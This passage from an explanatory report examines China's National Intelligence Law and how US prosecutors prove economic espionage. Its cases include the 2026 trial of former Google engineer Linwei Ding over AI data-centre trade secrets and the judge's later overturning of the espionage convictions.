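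Tanner was mostly concerned about foreigners doing business or studying in China and the pressure on their Chinese colleagues. Others have made much broader claims. In 2020 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) found that the law compels the telecoms company Huawei "to assist the Chinese government in espionage activities", according to Daily Journal's *FCC Designates Huawei As National Security Threat* (2020). An opinion piece, The Cipher Brief's *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), said Article 7 announced that the party would compel its citizens and companies to steal the world's secrets. The law contains no such instruction, and it mentions trade secrets only to forbid intelligence officers from leaking them.

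Some Chinese and American lawyers read the law more narrowly. Gu Bin, a law professor in Beijing, argued that Article 7 does not authorize pre-emptive spying because intelligence work "must be defensive in nature". The Diplomat (2019) replied that Gu thereby accepts the duty to spy and disputes only when it begins. In 2024, Jeremy Daum, a senior fellow at Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center, thought it "far from clear" that Article 7 was meant to make people gather or share information, since the article has no enforcement mechanism of its own and the law's penalties apply only to obstruction. The phrase "according to law" also makes other statutes apply, such as China's privacy law. Daum thought the best guide to what intelligence work means is Article 11, which concerns foreign threats to China.

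Daum has the stronger argument about the text. An order to steal Google's chip designs fits Article 11 badly, because the designs do not endanger China. But the article also protects China's "interests", and an agency that saw American export controls as an attack on those interests might stretch it to cover chips. Tanner acknowledged that Chinese laws are often vague and "hortatory" until officials issue detailed rules, which they may keep secret.

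The two disagree less about what happens when an officer asks for help. Daum accepted that a direct request from the security services would be hard to resist, and that China can spy even if the narrow reading is correct.

### Huawei's lawyers and Donald Clarke's reply

The fullest public argument over the law came from Huawei's attempt to stay in Western telecoms networks. In May 2018, the company gave the FCC a 37-page opinion from Zhong Lun, a Chinese law firm. Zhong Lun argued that no Chinese law lets officials demand a backdoor (hidden access to a network) and that companies need not act against their legitimate interests. It also said the intelligence law does not apply to Huawei's subsidiaries and employees abroad. Yang (2019) put the opinion's main claims to other lawyers in *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?*

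Lester Ross, an American lawyer in Beijing, called the backdoor argument "disingenuous" because it avoided the question of how Huawei must cooperate. Wang Congwei, a partner at a Beijing firm, said that Huawei "cannot refuse". Huawei also pointed to a review by the London firm Clifford Chance, which called the opinion sound but said the firm was not authorized to advise on Chinese law. Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* said that one of the opinion's two Chinese authors was a party member, and that lawyers in China who openly challenge the party risk disbarment or prison. The opinion could still be correct, but its authors would have found it difficult to reach any other conclusion.

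Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, objected to the whole approach, arguing that the statutes do not constrain the Chinese state, whatever they provide. Reynolds, in *US Legal Expert*, quotes him as calling Chinese courts "an arm of the state". Clarke also rejected the claim about subsidiaries, because a Chinese parent company must obey the authorities and can order its subsidiary to do the same.

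Huawei commissioned a rebuttal, which argued that the company could sue under China's Administrative Procedure Law and cited a court directory of millions of cases. However, suing an intelligence agency is very different from suing a licensing office. A partner at a Chinese law firm told Yang that "China does not have such a litigation path" for refusing investigators' demands. But another American scholar, Jacques deLisle of the University of Pennsylvania, submitted a statement that largely supported Huawei, as Clarke acknowledged in a note reproduced in the blog post *Huawei*.

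Clarke's argument is persuasive, but it weakens the case for citing the law as evidence of intent. If the party could already compel people without a statute, passing one in 2017 did little to change what it could do. Sinopsis, which is sharply critical of Beijing, likewise argues that the law "only codifies common practice". It suggests that Western governments cite the statute because that is easier than explaining China's political system or releasing classified evidence. The consultancy Oxford Analytica, in *China's new intelligence law codifies espionage* (2017), saw the law partly as an attempt to catch up with structures that other countries had built decades earlier.

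American officials have also used both arguments at once. In an order on ZTE, another Chinese telecoms company, the Federal Communications Commission cited ZTE's duty to cooperate with Beijing alongside the Chinese government's "general non-adherence to the law in any event". In 2012, five years before the National Intelligence Law, congressional investigators concluded that Chinese law appeared to oblige Huawei and ZTE to help the state, but they did not conclude that either company had breached national security.

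### Has China used the law to obtain trade secrets?

No Chinese agency is publicly known to have used the intelligence law to make someone hand over a foreign company's trade secrets. When Yang reported on the Huawei dispute in 2019, other lawyers and analysts said nobody had tested the law in this area. Yang also found no public example of a company refusing a request for data, apart from companies that had left China.

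In the best-known example of a company complying, Yahoo gave Chinese authorities information about the journalist Shi Tao's emails, and a court sentenced him to ten years in prison in 2005. The case shows that China could get data from a foreign company before the 2017 law, but it concerned political control at home and involved no commercial technology.

Secrecy may partly explain why no written demand for an employer's secrets has become public, because the law forbids people who assist intelligence work from revealing its secrets. But American prosecutors would have good reason to publish such a demand if they had one. The methods proved in court look more like ordinary recruitment. Xu Yanjun, an MSS officer whom an American jury convicted in 2021, approached aviation engineers with offers of paid trips to China.

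### Chinese citizens abroad

Article 7 applies to "any" citizen and does not exempt those who live abroad. Mannheimer Swartling, a Swedish law firm, concluded in 2019 that the law covers all Chinese citizens and could cover Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. The firm cautioned that it had read an English translation literally and had not interpreted the law as a Chinese court would. But Beijing's public position, stated in 2019 by Zhang Yesui, then a vice foreign minister, is that China asks its companies to "strictly abide by local laws" when they operate abroad.

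The law's practical reach abroad depends more on enforcement than on jurisdiction. Chinese police cannot lawfully detain an engineer in California for refusing to help, but they can put pressure on relatives, business interests or property in China, with or without a statute. Paul Haswell, a lawyer in Hong Kong, told Yang that the territorial question is a "red herring" for this reason. An engineer with elderly parents in Shanghai may therefore be much more vulnerable than one with no ties left in China.

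Under China's nationality law, people who settle abroad and become citizens of another country lose their Chinese citizenship. Article 7's duty on citizens therefore does not cover Chinese-born engineers who have become Americans, although they could still face pressure through their relatives.

### How American powers compare

The United States also compels companies to help its intelligence and law enforcement agencies. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which Congress added in 2008, lets the government order American communications providers to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. A special court reviews the program's rules but does not approve each target. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires providers under American jurisdiction to produce data they control even if they store it in another country. Congress passed it after Microsoft won an appeal against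 handing over data stored in Dublin.

*5G and National Security*, a paper from the Brussels think tank ECIPE, compared the position of Huawei and ZTE to that of American online services after the 2013 revelations about National Security Agency surveillance. The comparison is fair for a German customer choosing a supplier, because either supplier could receive a secret order from its government and the customer would probably never know.

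China's National Intelligence Law is broader than Section 702 and the CLOUD Act, which apply to providers of communications and computing services and concern data those providers carry or hold. No American statute places a general duty on every citizen to support intelligence work, and neither Section 702 nor the CLOUD Act could compel an American engineer in Shenzhen to copy an employer's designs.

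The other major difference is the role of the courts. Yahoo, which handed over Shi Tao's information in China, refused surveillance orders in the United States under a 2007 forerunner of Section 702. It challenged them before the surveillance court and an appeals court and lost both times. American judges often side with the government on national security, and much of the process is secret. But Yahoo could make the government defend its orders before judges the government did not control, and Microsoft won its appeal. Tanner also notes that companies and foundations have filed many suits against American demands for intelligence information and the accompanying secrecy rules. No comparable Chinese case is publicly known.

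### The law and Chinese AI companies in 2025 and 2026

The arguments about Huawei resurfaced in debates about AI after the Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention in January 2025. That March, OpenAI, an American competitor, told the US government that Chinese law requires DeepSeek to comply with demands for user data. OpenAI compared DeepSeek with Huawei and warned that the Chinese Communist Party could force DeepSeek to manipulate its models. In July, the Czech government banned DeepSeek's products from its public administration after the national cybersecurity agency warned that the company had to cooperate with Chinese authorities.

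The concern about user data is well founded. Lawyers told Yang that Huawei would find it especially hard to refuse a request for data stored in China, and the Data Security Law now sets fines for refusing. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Increasingly Global Legal Reach* (2023) warned that Beijing can compel Chinese companies to hand over foreigners' data collected on surveillance systems they sell abroad. But the risk depends on how people use a product. Someone who downloads an open model and runs it on an isolated computer sends DeepSeek nothing that Beijing could demand.

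By 2026, the argument had extended to people. In the America First Policy Institute testimony described earlier, Mahmood applied Article 7 to Chinese researchers in American AI laboratories. This is a much weaker use of the law because it concerns the conduct of individuals outside China rather than data inside it. His 38 percent figure counted researchers by where they had earned their undergraduate degrees, so it included any who had since become American citizens. It also did not measure how many had relatives or property through which Beijing could pressure them.

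### What the law can tell us about intent

A laboratory deciding who should have access to its most valuable models can reasonably plan for what the Chinese state could do, even if nobody has seen the state do it. But judging what the state intends requires evidence of what it has done. The National Intelligence Law has applied to every Chinese citizen since 2017, including the vast majority who have never stolen anything, so we cannot use it to identify which thefts officials ordered.

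The law is more relevant after a theft. Once an engineer has brought an employer's files to a company in Beijing, an intelligence agency could plausibly demand copies, whatever the engineer had planned, so a private theft can become useful to the state. But an agency could make the same demand for technology the company had bought or invented, and the possibility of such a demand does not establish the intent or knowledge that an economic espionage conviction requires.

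The law is even weaker evidence of racing. It came a month before China's national AI plan, but it does not mention AI and belonged to a series of laws, begun in 2014, meant to protect the party's rule and national security in every field. China would have had much the same reasons to pass it whether it was racing, catching up or mostly worried about foreign spies. China's newer economic laws respond more directly to the United States. China Kennisnetwerk (2026), a Dutch research network, describes a growing set of legal tools for countering sanctions, tariffs and export controls, which come mainly from the United States. Like the recruitment of chip engineers, these tools respond more to American restrictions than to American advances in AI.

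State security, police and military agencies can all invoke the law, so a local security bureau might demand a rival's newest AI designs without any instruction from the leaders who set China's AI policy. Even a written demand would be evidence of those leaders' intent only if it could be traced to them.

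## What US prosecutors must prove to tie a theft to a foreign government

When American prosecutors try to tie a theft to the Chinese state under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, jurors decide what the defendant intended or knew, not what the Chinese government wanted. Nardini (2024), writing for a federal appeals court in *United States v. Zheng*, traced the Act to a worry in Congress that spying was shifting from military secrets to commercial ones after the cold war.

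### The two crimes side by side

The Act created the crimes of economic espionage, in the United States Code's *§1831. Economic espionage* (2021), and theft of trade secrets, in § 1832. Both sections also cover attempts and conspiracies.

| | Economic espionage (§ 1831) | Theft of trade secrets (§ 1832) |
|---|---|---|
| Material | A trade secret | A trade secret related to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce |
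| Conduct | Knowingly taking, copying or sending it without permission, or receiving, buying or possessing it knowing that someone stole it | The same |
| Beneficiary | A foreign government, instrumentality or agent | Anyone other than the owner |
| Kind of benefit | Any | Economic |
| Harm to the owner | Not required | The thief must intend it or know it will follow |
| Maximum prison term | 15 years | 10 years |

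The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* calls trade secret theft a more complicated offense than economic espionage. For theft, prosecutors must also prove that the thief meant someone other than the owner to gain economically, and intended or knew that the owner would be harmed. Economic espionage has fewer elements, but the outcome of most of the cases below depended on one of them, the foreign beneficiary. An organization convicted of economic espionage can be fined up to $10 million or three times the value of the secret, whichever is larger, according to PolicyRisk's *§1831 Economic Espionage*.

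A trade secret doesn't have to be important technology. In the case of the Boeing engineer Dongfan Chung, two of the secrets were lists of the tasks and working hours needed to fit a new antenna to the space shuttle. NASA never fitted the antenna, but the lists still qualified because a competitor could have used them to see how Boeing worked and where to underbid it. In a conspiracy case, the files don't have to be trade secrets, as long as the conspirators believed they were.

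### Who counts as the state, and what counts as a benefit

Under the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), foreign instrumentalities include bodies that a foreign government owns, controls or has substantially "sponsored". Sponsorship is the most important of these criteria for talent programs because it can cover a private start-up that depends on government grants. But state ownership does not guarantee a conviction. The Daily Journal reported that a judge acquitted the state-owned chipmaker Fujian Jinhua of economic espionage after a trial without a jury.

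"Benefit" is just as broad. A House committee wrote in 1996 that it covers reputational, strategic and tactical gains as well as economic ones. Someone who steals an engine design to bring a ministry prestige could therefore be guilty even if the ministry makes no money from it.

Xiaoqing Zheng, a General Electric engineer convicted over turbine designs, argued that "espionage" requires a government to sponsor or coordinate the spying. His argument had some support in a 1996 Senate statement, which told enforcement agencies not to use § 1831 against foreign corporations without evidence of such sponsorship or coordination. The appeals court rejected the argument, writing that a volunteer spy is "just as guilty as one recruited and handled by a foreign ...". It reasoned that the statute mentions a foreign government only as the recipient of the intended benefit. It read the Senate statement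 as a warning about foreign companies with no state ties and as advice to prosecutors on which cases to bring.

Ninth Circuit guidance is not entirely consistent on whether prosecutors must prove a foreign government's involvement. The circuit's *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*, a model jury instruction for courts in California and other western states, has a comment advising judges to use it when there is evidence of "foreign government sponsored or coordinated intelligence activity". But the instruction does not require the jury to find such activity, and the same court had already held in Chung's case that intent alone is enough.

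Unlike the economic espionage law, the law against acting as an unregistered foreign agent, 18 U.S.C. § 951, requires a foreign government's involvement. Prosecutors must prove that the person agreed to operate under a foreign official's direction or control. A § 951 charge is therefore better evidence of what a state wanted than an economic espionage charge.

### Requests from officials

Chung was convicted of both charges. *United States v. Chung* (Graber, 2011) recounts unusually full evidence of tasking. In 1985, Chung visited an aircraft factory under China's aviation ministry and received a list of technical questions, including how to calculate when metal fatigue would wear out an aircraft or helicopter. He later sent answers and 27 manuals. Material on the B-1 bomber went through China's education consul in San Francisco.

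In 1987 Gu Weihao, a senior aviation official, asked an engineer named Chung for help with an airliner and the space shuttle. Gu offered to pay for a trip to Guangzhou, suggested "visiting relatives in China" as a cover story, and recommended sending information through another engineer, Chi Mak, as a safer channel. When federal agents searched Chung's home in 2006, they found about 300,000 pages of Boeing and Rockwell documents. Prosecutors identified six of the documents as trade secrets. Chung said they were for a book, but the trial judge did not believe him and sentenced him to 188 months.

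None of the letters asked for the six documents, and nobody could prove that Chung had sent them to China. The appeals court upheld the convictions because Chung had a long history of supplying similar material to Chinese officials who had asked for it.

### A job with a military supplier

In February 2007, Hanjuan Jin, a Motorola software engineer, returned from a long medical leave and downloaded thousands of company documents within days. She was stopped at a Chicago airport with a one-way ticket to China and $31,000. She planned to work for Sun Kaisens, a Chinese company that develops telecommunications equipment for the military, and was carrying Chinese military documents that Sun Kaisens had given her to review.

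In *United States v. Hanjuan Jin*, prosecutors argued that Jin must have known the Chinese government would benefit from her theft, because the stolen files concerned telecommunications and her future employer, Sun Kaisens, supplied the army. Judge Castillo convicted her of theft because she meant to use the files to prepare for her new job. He acquitted her of economic espionage because nobody had asked her to take the files and prosecutors had not shown that she planned to give them even to Sun Kaisens.

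The technology was also a poor match for the military documents. The files described iDEN, an aging Motorola phone system, while the documents mostly called for newer, incompatible systems. Castillo found "plenty of speculative proof" that China might have benefited, but he did not consider that enough.

### Applications for state money

Chinese grants and talent programs are the most relevant kind of evidence for the AI cases, and courts have treated them in different ways.

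Lan Lee and Yuefei Ge worked for NetLogic Microsystems, a Silicon Valley chip company. Prosecutors said that in 2003 the two took designs for an unreleased chip and sought money for a start-up from China's 863 Program, a state research fund, and that the Chinese military was a major user of the program. Robertson (2009) reported for the Associated Press that Lee and Ge were the first defendants to face a jury for economic espionage. The jury acquitted them on two counts and deadlocked on three, including both espionage counts, on which nine of the twelve jurors favored acquittal.

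Judge James Ware then threw out the espionage counts. He ruled that prosecutors had to show an intention to confer a benefit on China, "not receive a benefit from it", and that planning to apply for a grant showed only an intention to receive one. The case ended without a conviction.

The chemist Xiaorong You, whom a jury convicted on every count in 2021, also wanted Chinese money for a start-up. At Coca-Cola, she had access to other companies' secret formulas for drink-can linings free of the chemical BPA. She planned to make such linings in China with a local company, the Weihai Jinhong Group. According to *United States v. You* (Boggs, 2023), her Thousand Talents application said the venture would "break the international monopoly" on the technology, help Chinese exporters avoid foreign restrictions on BPA and advance the government's industrial plans.

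The venture won a national award and received support from Shandong Province and the city of Weihai. Weihai officials twice traveled with her to Italy, where they tried to recruit a chemical company as a partner. The Justice Department put the grants at "millions of dollars", while the appeals court described roughly $150,000 plus promises of a salary subsidy, a laboratory, research funds, housing and a car.

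Her lawyers asked the trial judge to tell the jury that a benefit must be more than what "might flow simply from doing business" in a country. The judge refused. The appeals court found the refusal harmless because the Chinese government had substantially sponsored and controlled the venture, making it a foreign instrumentality. Even if the venture had not been one, she had promised the state more than ordinary tax revenue. The court upheld the convictions but sent the 168-month sentence back because the trial judge had confused expected sales with expected profits.

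In the turbine case, the Thousand Talents program selected Zheng in 2012, and from about 2016 Zheng helped start two companies in China to make turbine seals. Zheng sought local government funding, drafted a progress report for local leaders that cited the national Five-Year Plan, and negotiated with state universities and a state research institute. Several of the documents were drafts, and one university contract lacked the university's signature, but this mattered little because the issue was what Zheng intended. The appeals court held that a jury could treat even Zheng's own companies as foreign instrumentalities.

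Lee and Ge had only planned to ask for money, while Xiaorong You and Zheng told officials what China would gain and dealt with them over months or years. That explains much of the difference in outcome, but Ware's distinction is hard to maintain. A government that funds a start-up expects something in return, so most applicants offer it a benefit to get the money. Nardini accepted this, noting that someone who intends to enrich himself can also intend to benefit someone else.

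Grant applications are imperfect evidence, though, because applicants write them to please funders. The judge who sentenced Xiaorong You dismissed the profit forecasts in her Thousand Talents application as probable "puffery". The patriotic passages could have been puffery too, but they were still evidence of what she knew. Knowing that a theft will benefit a foreign government is enough for a conviction, even if the thief doesn't care about that benefit.

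Knowledge can be quite easy to prove this way. Barry Naughton, an economist who studies China, testified at her trial that "every educated Chinese person" is aware of the state's strategy for acquiring technology. Her lawyers called this an ethnic stereotype, but the appeals court disagreed because the testimony described government policy and left the jury to decide what she had intended. But if prosecutors had little more than such testimony, they would come close to inferring a defendant's knowledge from where that person grew up. The application and the officials on the trips were much better evidence because they concerned her own conduct.

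### When the intent must exist

Prosecutors must prove that, at the time of the crime, the defendant intended it to benefit a foreign government or knew that it would. This was the hardest issue in Chung's case. The statute of limitations limited the charges to conduct after February 6, 2003, but Gu's last known request dated from 1988, and Gu had retired in 1992.

Prosecutors charged Chung with possessing the secrets, and his possession continued until the 2006 search. They therefore had to prove intent at some point after February 2003, rather than on the day he first took each document home. The appeals court reasoned that his earlier intent had persisted. Chung had given talks on the shuttle in China in 2001, downloaded more than 500 shuttle specifications just before another trip in 2002, and spent much of early 2003 indexing them. But the judges found that the old letters were too little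 evidence that Chung was still conspiring with Gu, and they upheld the conspiracy conviction only because of his continuing link to Chi Mak.

A defendant's intent is harder to infer from later conduct than from earlier conduct. In Ding's case, the judge found it "very hard" to conclude what Ding had intended in April from what Ding did in September or October, Courthouse News reported. Someone who has supplied officials for years probably still intends to, but an engineer who applies to a talent program months after copying files may not have intended to help a government when copying them. An application is therefore much stronger evidence of intent if it came before the theft, or if the defendant took more files afterward.

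### How often prosecutors use each charge

Prosecutors charge economic espionage far less often than theft under Section 1832, which covers any commercial theft, including one American company's theft from another. By Robertson's account, only eight economic espionage cases had reached a settlement or a trial by November 2009, thirteen years after Congress passed the Act. Six settled, and the other two were the trials of Chung and of Lee and Ge. The first jury conviction for economic espionage came later, according to the Justice Department, against Walter Liew and others who sold DuPont's secrets to Chinese state-owned companies.

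Prosecutors often charge both economic espionage and trade secret theft over the same files. Jin faced three counts of each, and Ding seven of each. A jury or judge can then convict on theft without accepting the link to a foreign state, as happened in Jin's case. Zheng's jury, however, convicted on conspiracy to commit economic espionage and acquitted or deadlocked on every other count, including all the theft counts.

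### What a verdict reveals about the state

A conviction under § 1831 does not necessarily mean that any official planned the theft, so conclusions about the state's role must rest on the evidence behind the verdict. Chung's case contains strong evidence of state direction, because aviation officials named the technology they wanted and arranged secret ways to get it. But they did so in the 1980s, when China's aircraft industry was far behind America's, and their requests look more like catching up than racing.

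The cases of Xiaorong You and Zheng better fit state encouragement. Officials offered money for technology that China lacked, and the two engineers took their employers' files while building companies to supply it. Neither appeals court described an official asking for a stolen document. Naughton testified that Beijing would rather acquire technology legally, but also that a talent-program applicant could win a grant for technology that belonged to someone else. That suggests the government was willing to tolerate theft, but doesn't show that it planned any. The technology in Xiaorong You's case, linings for drink cans, is also an unlikely target for a country racing to lead the world in strategic technology.

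An acquittal does not prove that the state had no part. Posner (2013), in *United States v. Jin*, explains that Castillo, the judge who acquitted Jin of economic espionage, thought she was guilty, but not beyond a reasonable doubt. At sentencing, a judge needs only to find something more likely than not. Castillo found by that standard that Jin had known or intended that a foreign government would benefit, and increased her offense level. Her 48-month sentence reflected that increase.

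A state can also direct a theft without the thief knowing. Suppose an officer of China's Ministry of State Security poses as the head of a private company and pays an engineer to steal chip designs. If the engineer believes the story, he or she is guilty of theft but not of economic espionage.

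## The Google case: United States v. Linwei Ding

When a San Francisco jury found Linwei Ding guilty in January 2026, the Department of Justice announced the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. Seven months later, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage half of the verdict. He relied largely on the rule that a defendant must have the required intent at the time of the crime, so the order of events matters.

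### A job search in China

Ding finished college in Dalian, in northeastern China, and moved to California at 23. After a master's degree and two jobs at chip-design companies, he joined Google in May 2019. He worked on software for Google's AI data centers, which gave him access to confidential documents about how they operate.

The Wire China, a magazine that covers China's economy, published the fullest account of the trial evidence. In August 2020 Ding began exchanging messages with Julian Li, a recruiter in China. The conversation lapsed, then resumed in May 2021, and by early 2022 Li had put Ding in touch with six Chinese companies, with little result. The internet company Meituan thought he had too little experience developing chips. Another company worried that someone used to Google's in-house systems would adapt badly elsewhere. A company determined to obtain Google's designs would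 have found his experience with those systems attractive.

In April 2022 Li passed Ding an invitation from Yuan Ye, the chairman of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a data security and encryption startup in which the payments company Ant Group had recently invested. Yuan wanted a chief technology officer. He and Ding spoke in May, and Ding first uploaded Google files on May 21. In June Yuan offered him the job at 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800), plus a bonus and stock. Ding accepted without telling Google.

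That August, Yuan sent Ding a screenshot that mentioned Moma, Google's internal website, and asked him to tell Rongshu's software team about it. Ding said it would be better to wait until he was back. When Yuan asked about confidentiality, Ding said that the documents were restricted but that knowledge was not, once a person had left the job. This exchange is the closest the reported evidence comes to a request for Google's secrets. Yuan was a private businessman, and the uploads had started three months earlier.

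Ding spent the winter of 2022 to 2023 in China, and OpenAI released ChatGPT while he was there. In January Yuan wrote to him that the path to artificial general intelligence had opened and that it was time to build a team. By February the two planned to buy many Nvidia chips and build a supercomputer for training language models. A consultancy helped them seek $5 million to $8 million, and in April they pitched to IDG Capital, Sequoia's China arm and Sinovation Ventures, none of which invested. Ding left Rongshu late that month.

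Yuan and Ding reacted quickly to an American advance, as people at a company in a race would. Their reaction is poor evidence of whether the Chinese government intended to race, though, and it cannot explain why the copying began, because Ding's first upload came six months before ChatGPT was released.

### What Ding copied

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Ding copied material from Google's internal documents into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Matt Linton, a member of Google's security team, told the jury that the pasting had removed details that Google's monitoring software relied on, such as the name of the source folder.

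Prosecutors saw the method as a way to avoid detection. Ding's lawyers said he was simply a diligent notetaker, and the same application also contained his summary of a self-help book. An old note-taking habit could explain why he made the notes, but it is a weaker explanation for why he moved hundreds of them to an account outside Google.

Published figures for the theft vary because they measure different things. Ding uploaded 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages. Prosecutors alleged that 105 of those documents, totaling 2,425 pages, contained trade secrets. They sorted the 105 into seven categories and eventually charged Ding with one count of theft and one of economic espionage for each category.

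In his first three months of uploading, from May to July 2022, Ding copied nearly 600 documents from Google, including 55 of the 105 alleged trade secrets, The Wire China reported. He was dealing with Rongshu at the time and had not yet founded his own company.

Three of the seven categories concern the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip Google designed for AI. They cover the chip's internal specifications, the machines and larger systems Google builds around it, and the software that runs them. Two more concern graphics processing units (GPUs), which Google buys from another company but installs in machines of its own design. The other two cover the hardware and software of the SmartNIC, a card that moves data very quickly across a large network.

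Training a large AI model requires a company to connect thousands of chips, split the work among them and keep data moving fast enough that few sit idle. Google's files described how it does this, including the software that assigns tasks to the machines, but none of the categories covered an AI model itself. A Chinese company could have bought or smuggled the chips and still lacked this knowledge, so the files were plausibly valuable to a startup that wanted to build computing clusters.

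The value of the documents is hard to judge. Steve Novak, an expert witness for the defense, found it "very implausible" that anyone could replicate Google's system, or even parts of it, from the 105 documents. If he is right, that would limit the damage, but it does not rebut the theft charge, because a secret can be valuable to a competitor even if it is not a complete set of plans.

### Zhisuan and its state-linked prospects

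On May 30, 2023, Ding applied to the incubator MiraclePlus as chief executive of a new company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which he incorporated in October. Lu Qi, a former Microsoft executive, had founded MiraclePlus in 2019 after the American incubator Y Combinator gave up its Chinese branch, which Lu had run. MiraclePlus kept much of Y Combinator's model and, under its standard agreement, paid $300,000 for 7 percent of each startup it accepted.

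Prosecutors said Ding deceived MiraclePlus to get in. He submitted a video in which, they alleged, he explained technology that Google had built. He listed a Google vice president he had never met as his reference and gave an email address that prosecutors said he had created himself. When a MiraclePlus intern wrote to that address to arrange a call, whoever replied asked for a phone call rather than a video interview. Ding then downloaded a program that disguises voices. It is unclear whether the call took place, but MiraclePlus admitted him in late August.

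Ding and his small staff spent the autumn looking for partners and customers, many of them tied to the Chinese state. The contacts below come from The Wire China's account of the trial.

| Body | What it is | How far Ding got |
|---|---|---|
| Lingang Group | State-owned enterprise in Shanghai | Ding told Lu that it would invest 10 million yuan and provide computing power if Lu took part |
| Mingyue Lake High-Tech Zone | Government-sponsored development area in Chongqing | A meeting with officials |
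| Southwest University of Science and Technology | University in Sichuan | An agreement with its research institute to apply together for research projects, including national ones |
| Sugon | State-owned supercomputing company | A name on a list of prospective customers |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | A name on the same list |
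| China Mobile's Chengdu institute | Research arm of a telecoms company | A name on the same list |
| Xuhui district, Shanghai | Local government that oversees a talent program | An application |

Ding presented Zhisuan to investors at MiraclePlus's demonstration day in Beijing on November 24. One slide described him as one of fewer than ten people in the world who had built, or could build, a computing platform with tens of thousands of chips. A company document from the following week said of Google's platform that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it" and then adapt it to Chinese conditions.

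A presentation for investors cited the State Council's 2017 AI plan, which called for high-performance computing infrastructure, and newer rules that encouraged independent innovation in chips and algorithms. A December 14 internal memo proposed selling services to state-controlled bodies, including government agencies and universities. The documents show that Ding knew what Beijing wanted and hoped to profit from it. But founders in any country might cite government policy to persuade investors that a market exists, so the references are weak evidence that he aimed to serve the state.

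Ding wrote the talent-program application around the same time. A single district of Shanghai oversaw the program, which put it lower in the hierarchy than American descriptions of a "PRC talent program" suggest. In the Department of Justice's translation, Ding promised to help China reach computing capabilities "on par with the international level". That phrase describes catching up, but it comes from an applicant's sales pitch, so it is better evidence of what Ding thought officials would pay for than of what they planned.

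### How Google found out

Google first noticed a much smaller set of files, which Ding uploaded to a second personal account on December 2 while in China. Some contained information about Google employees, so investigators suspected that he might be leaving and planning to poach colleagues. When an investigator questioned him by video on December 8, Ding denied having another job and signed a statement that he had deleted all the confidential material he held. The investigator, unaware of the earlier uploads, closed the case. That week, at Ding's request, an intern had been swiping Ding's badge at a Google entrance so that he would appear to be at work in California.

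Within the next three weeks, Ding downloaded the stolen trade secrets from the cloud to his own computer, booked a one-way flight to Beijing for January 7 and resigned. Then someone outside Google told the company about his presentation in Beijing, and Google suspended his access. The next morning he came to the campus and bulk-deleted the PDF files from his laptop, along with the voice-changing program. FBI agents searched his home on January 6.

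The false statement and the deletions are strong evidence that Ding knew he had no right to the files, but they reveal much less about whom he meant to benefit. An employee secretly founding a competitor would have had the same reasons to hide it, even if no government was likely to be a customer.

### The charges and the trial

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) charged Ding with four counts of theft and no espionage. In February 2025, prosecutors replaced it with the indictment that charged seven counts of each. They added a section on Ding's intent to benefit the Chinese government, which cited the investor presentation, the talent-program application and the December 14 memo. Everything in that section dated from November or December 2023, but the espionage counts covered conduct from June 2022 to April 17, 2023. The gap in time that later undid those convictions was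 therefore already in the indictment.

Ding's lawyers asked Chhabria to dismiss the espionage counts because no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. He refused, ruling that the statute requires no such involvement, according to Courthouse News. The appeals court had ruled the same way in Xiaoqing Zheng's case. But Chhabria was skeptical of the allegations. In April 2025 he wondered aloud whether prosecutors would have brought the case if it had involved another country, and in his June ruling he wrote that the claim that Ding was trying to benefit China rather than himself "seems dubious", according to Law360. A judge deciding whether to dismiss an indictment must assume its allegations are true, so these doubts were not grounds for dismissal.

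The trial lasted 11 days in January 2026. Prosecutor Casey Boome told jurors that starting a company in China or wanting China to succeed was not a crime. Boome said Ding stole partly to get rich from his startup and partly to help state-controlled Chinese bodies reach their AI targets. The Department of Justice later said the evidence showed that Ding meant to help two state-controlled entities by assisting with an AI supercomputer and collaborating on custom chips.

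Defense lawyer Lora Krsulich said Ding might have been a bad employee but that this was not a crime. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the alleged secrets to anyone, or that he had opened the notes after uploading them. Another defense lawyer, Grant Fondo, said in his closing argument that for months Ding had apparently "intended to do stuff that he never actually did", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

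On the day of the search, Ding told the FBI that he had taken the notes only for his career and had not tried to sell anything. Jurors did not hear this because Chhabria excluded the interview on the grounds that the agents had not read Ding his rights.

The defense's argument that Ding had not used the files had some merit, but neither economic espionage nor trade secret theft requires a defendant to use or sell what he takes, and the December download suggests that Ding still wanted the files. The jury convicted him on all 14 counts after deliberating for about three hours, a short time for a case involving 105 technical documents and two different kinds of intent.

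Four days later, the Washington think tank FDD (2026) presented the case as part of a Chinese effort to surpass the United States by exploiting American advances. It also wrote that Ding had "worked with" Chinese talent programs to deliver Google's technology to state-controlled firms. But the trial evidence showed only an application to one program, written months after the uploads had ended, and no delivery to anyone.

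### Why the judge threw out the espionage convictions

In February Ding's lawyers asked for an acquittal or a new trial. In mid-June Chhabria rejected their claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, Law360 reported. On June 29 he put off deciding whether prosecutors had proved that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government, but he refused to overturn the rest of the verdict, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

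Chhabria had already raised that question at a hearing on June 23, which Courthouse News covered in *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors had told the jury that Ding stole the secrets between May 2022 and April 2023. But their evidence that he wanted to work with state bodies came from autumn 2023, after the theft was complete in Chhabria's view. He called it a "real stretch" to say that a reasonable jury could find, beyond a reasonable doubt, that Ding had the intent when he made the uploads.

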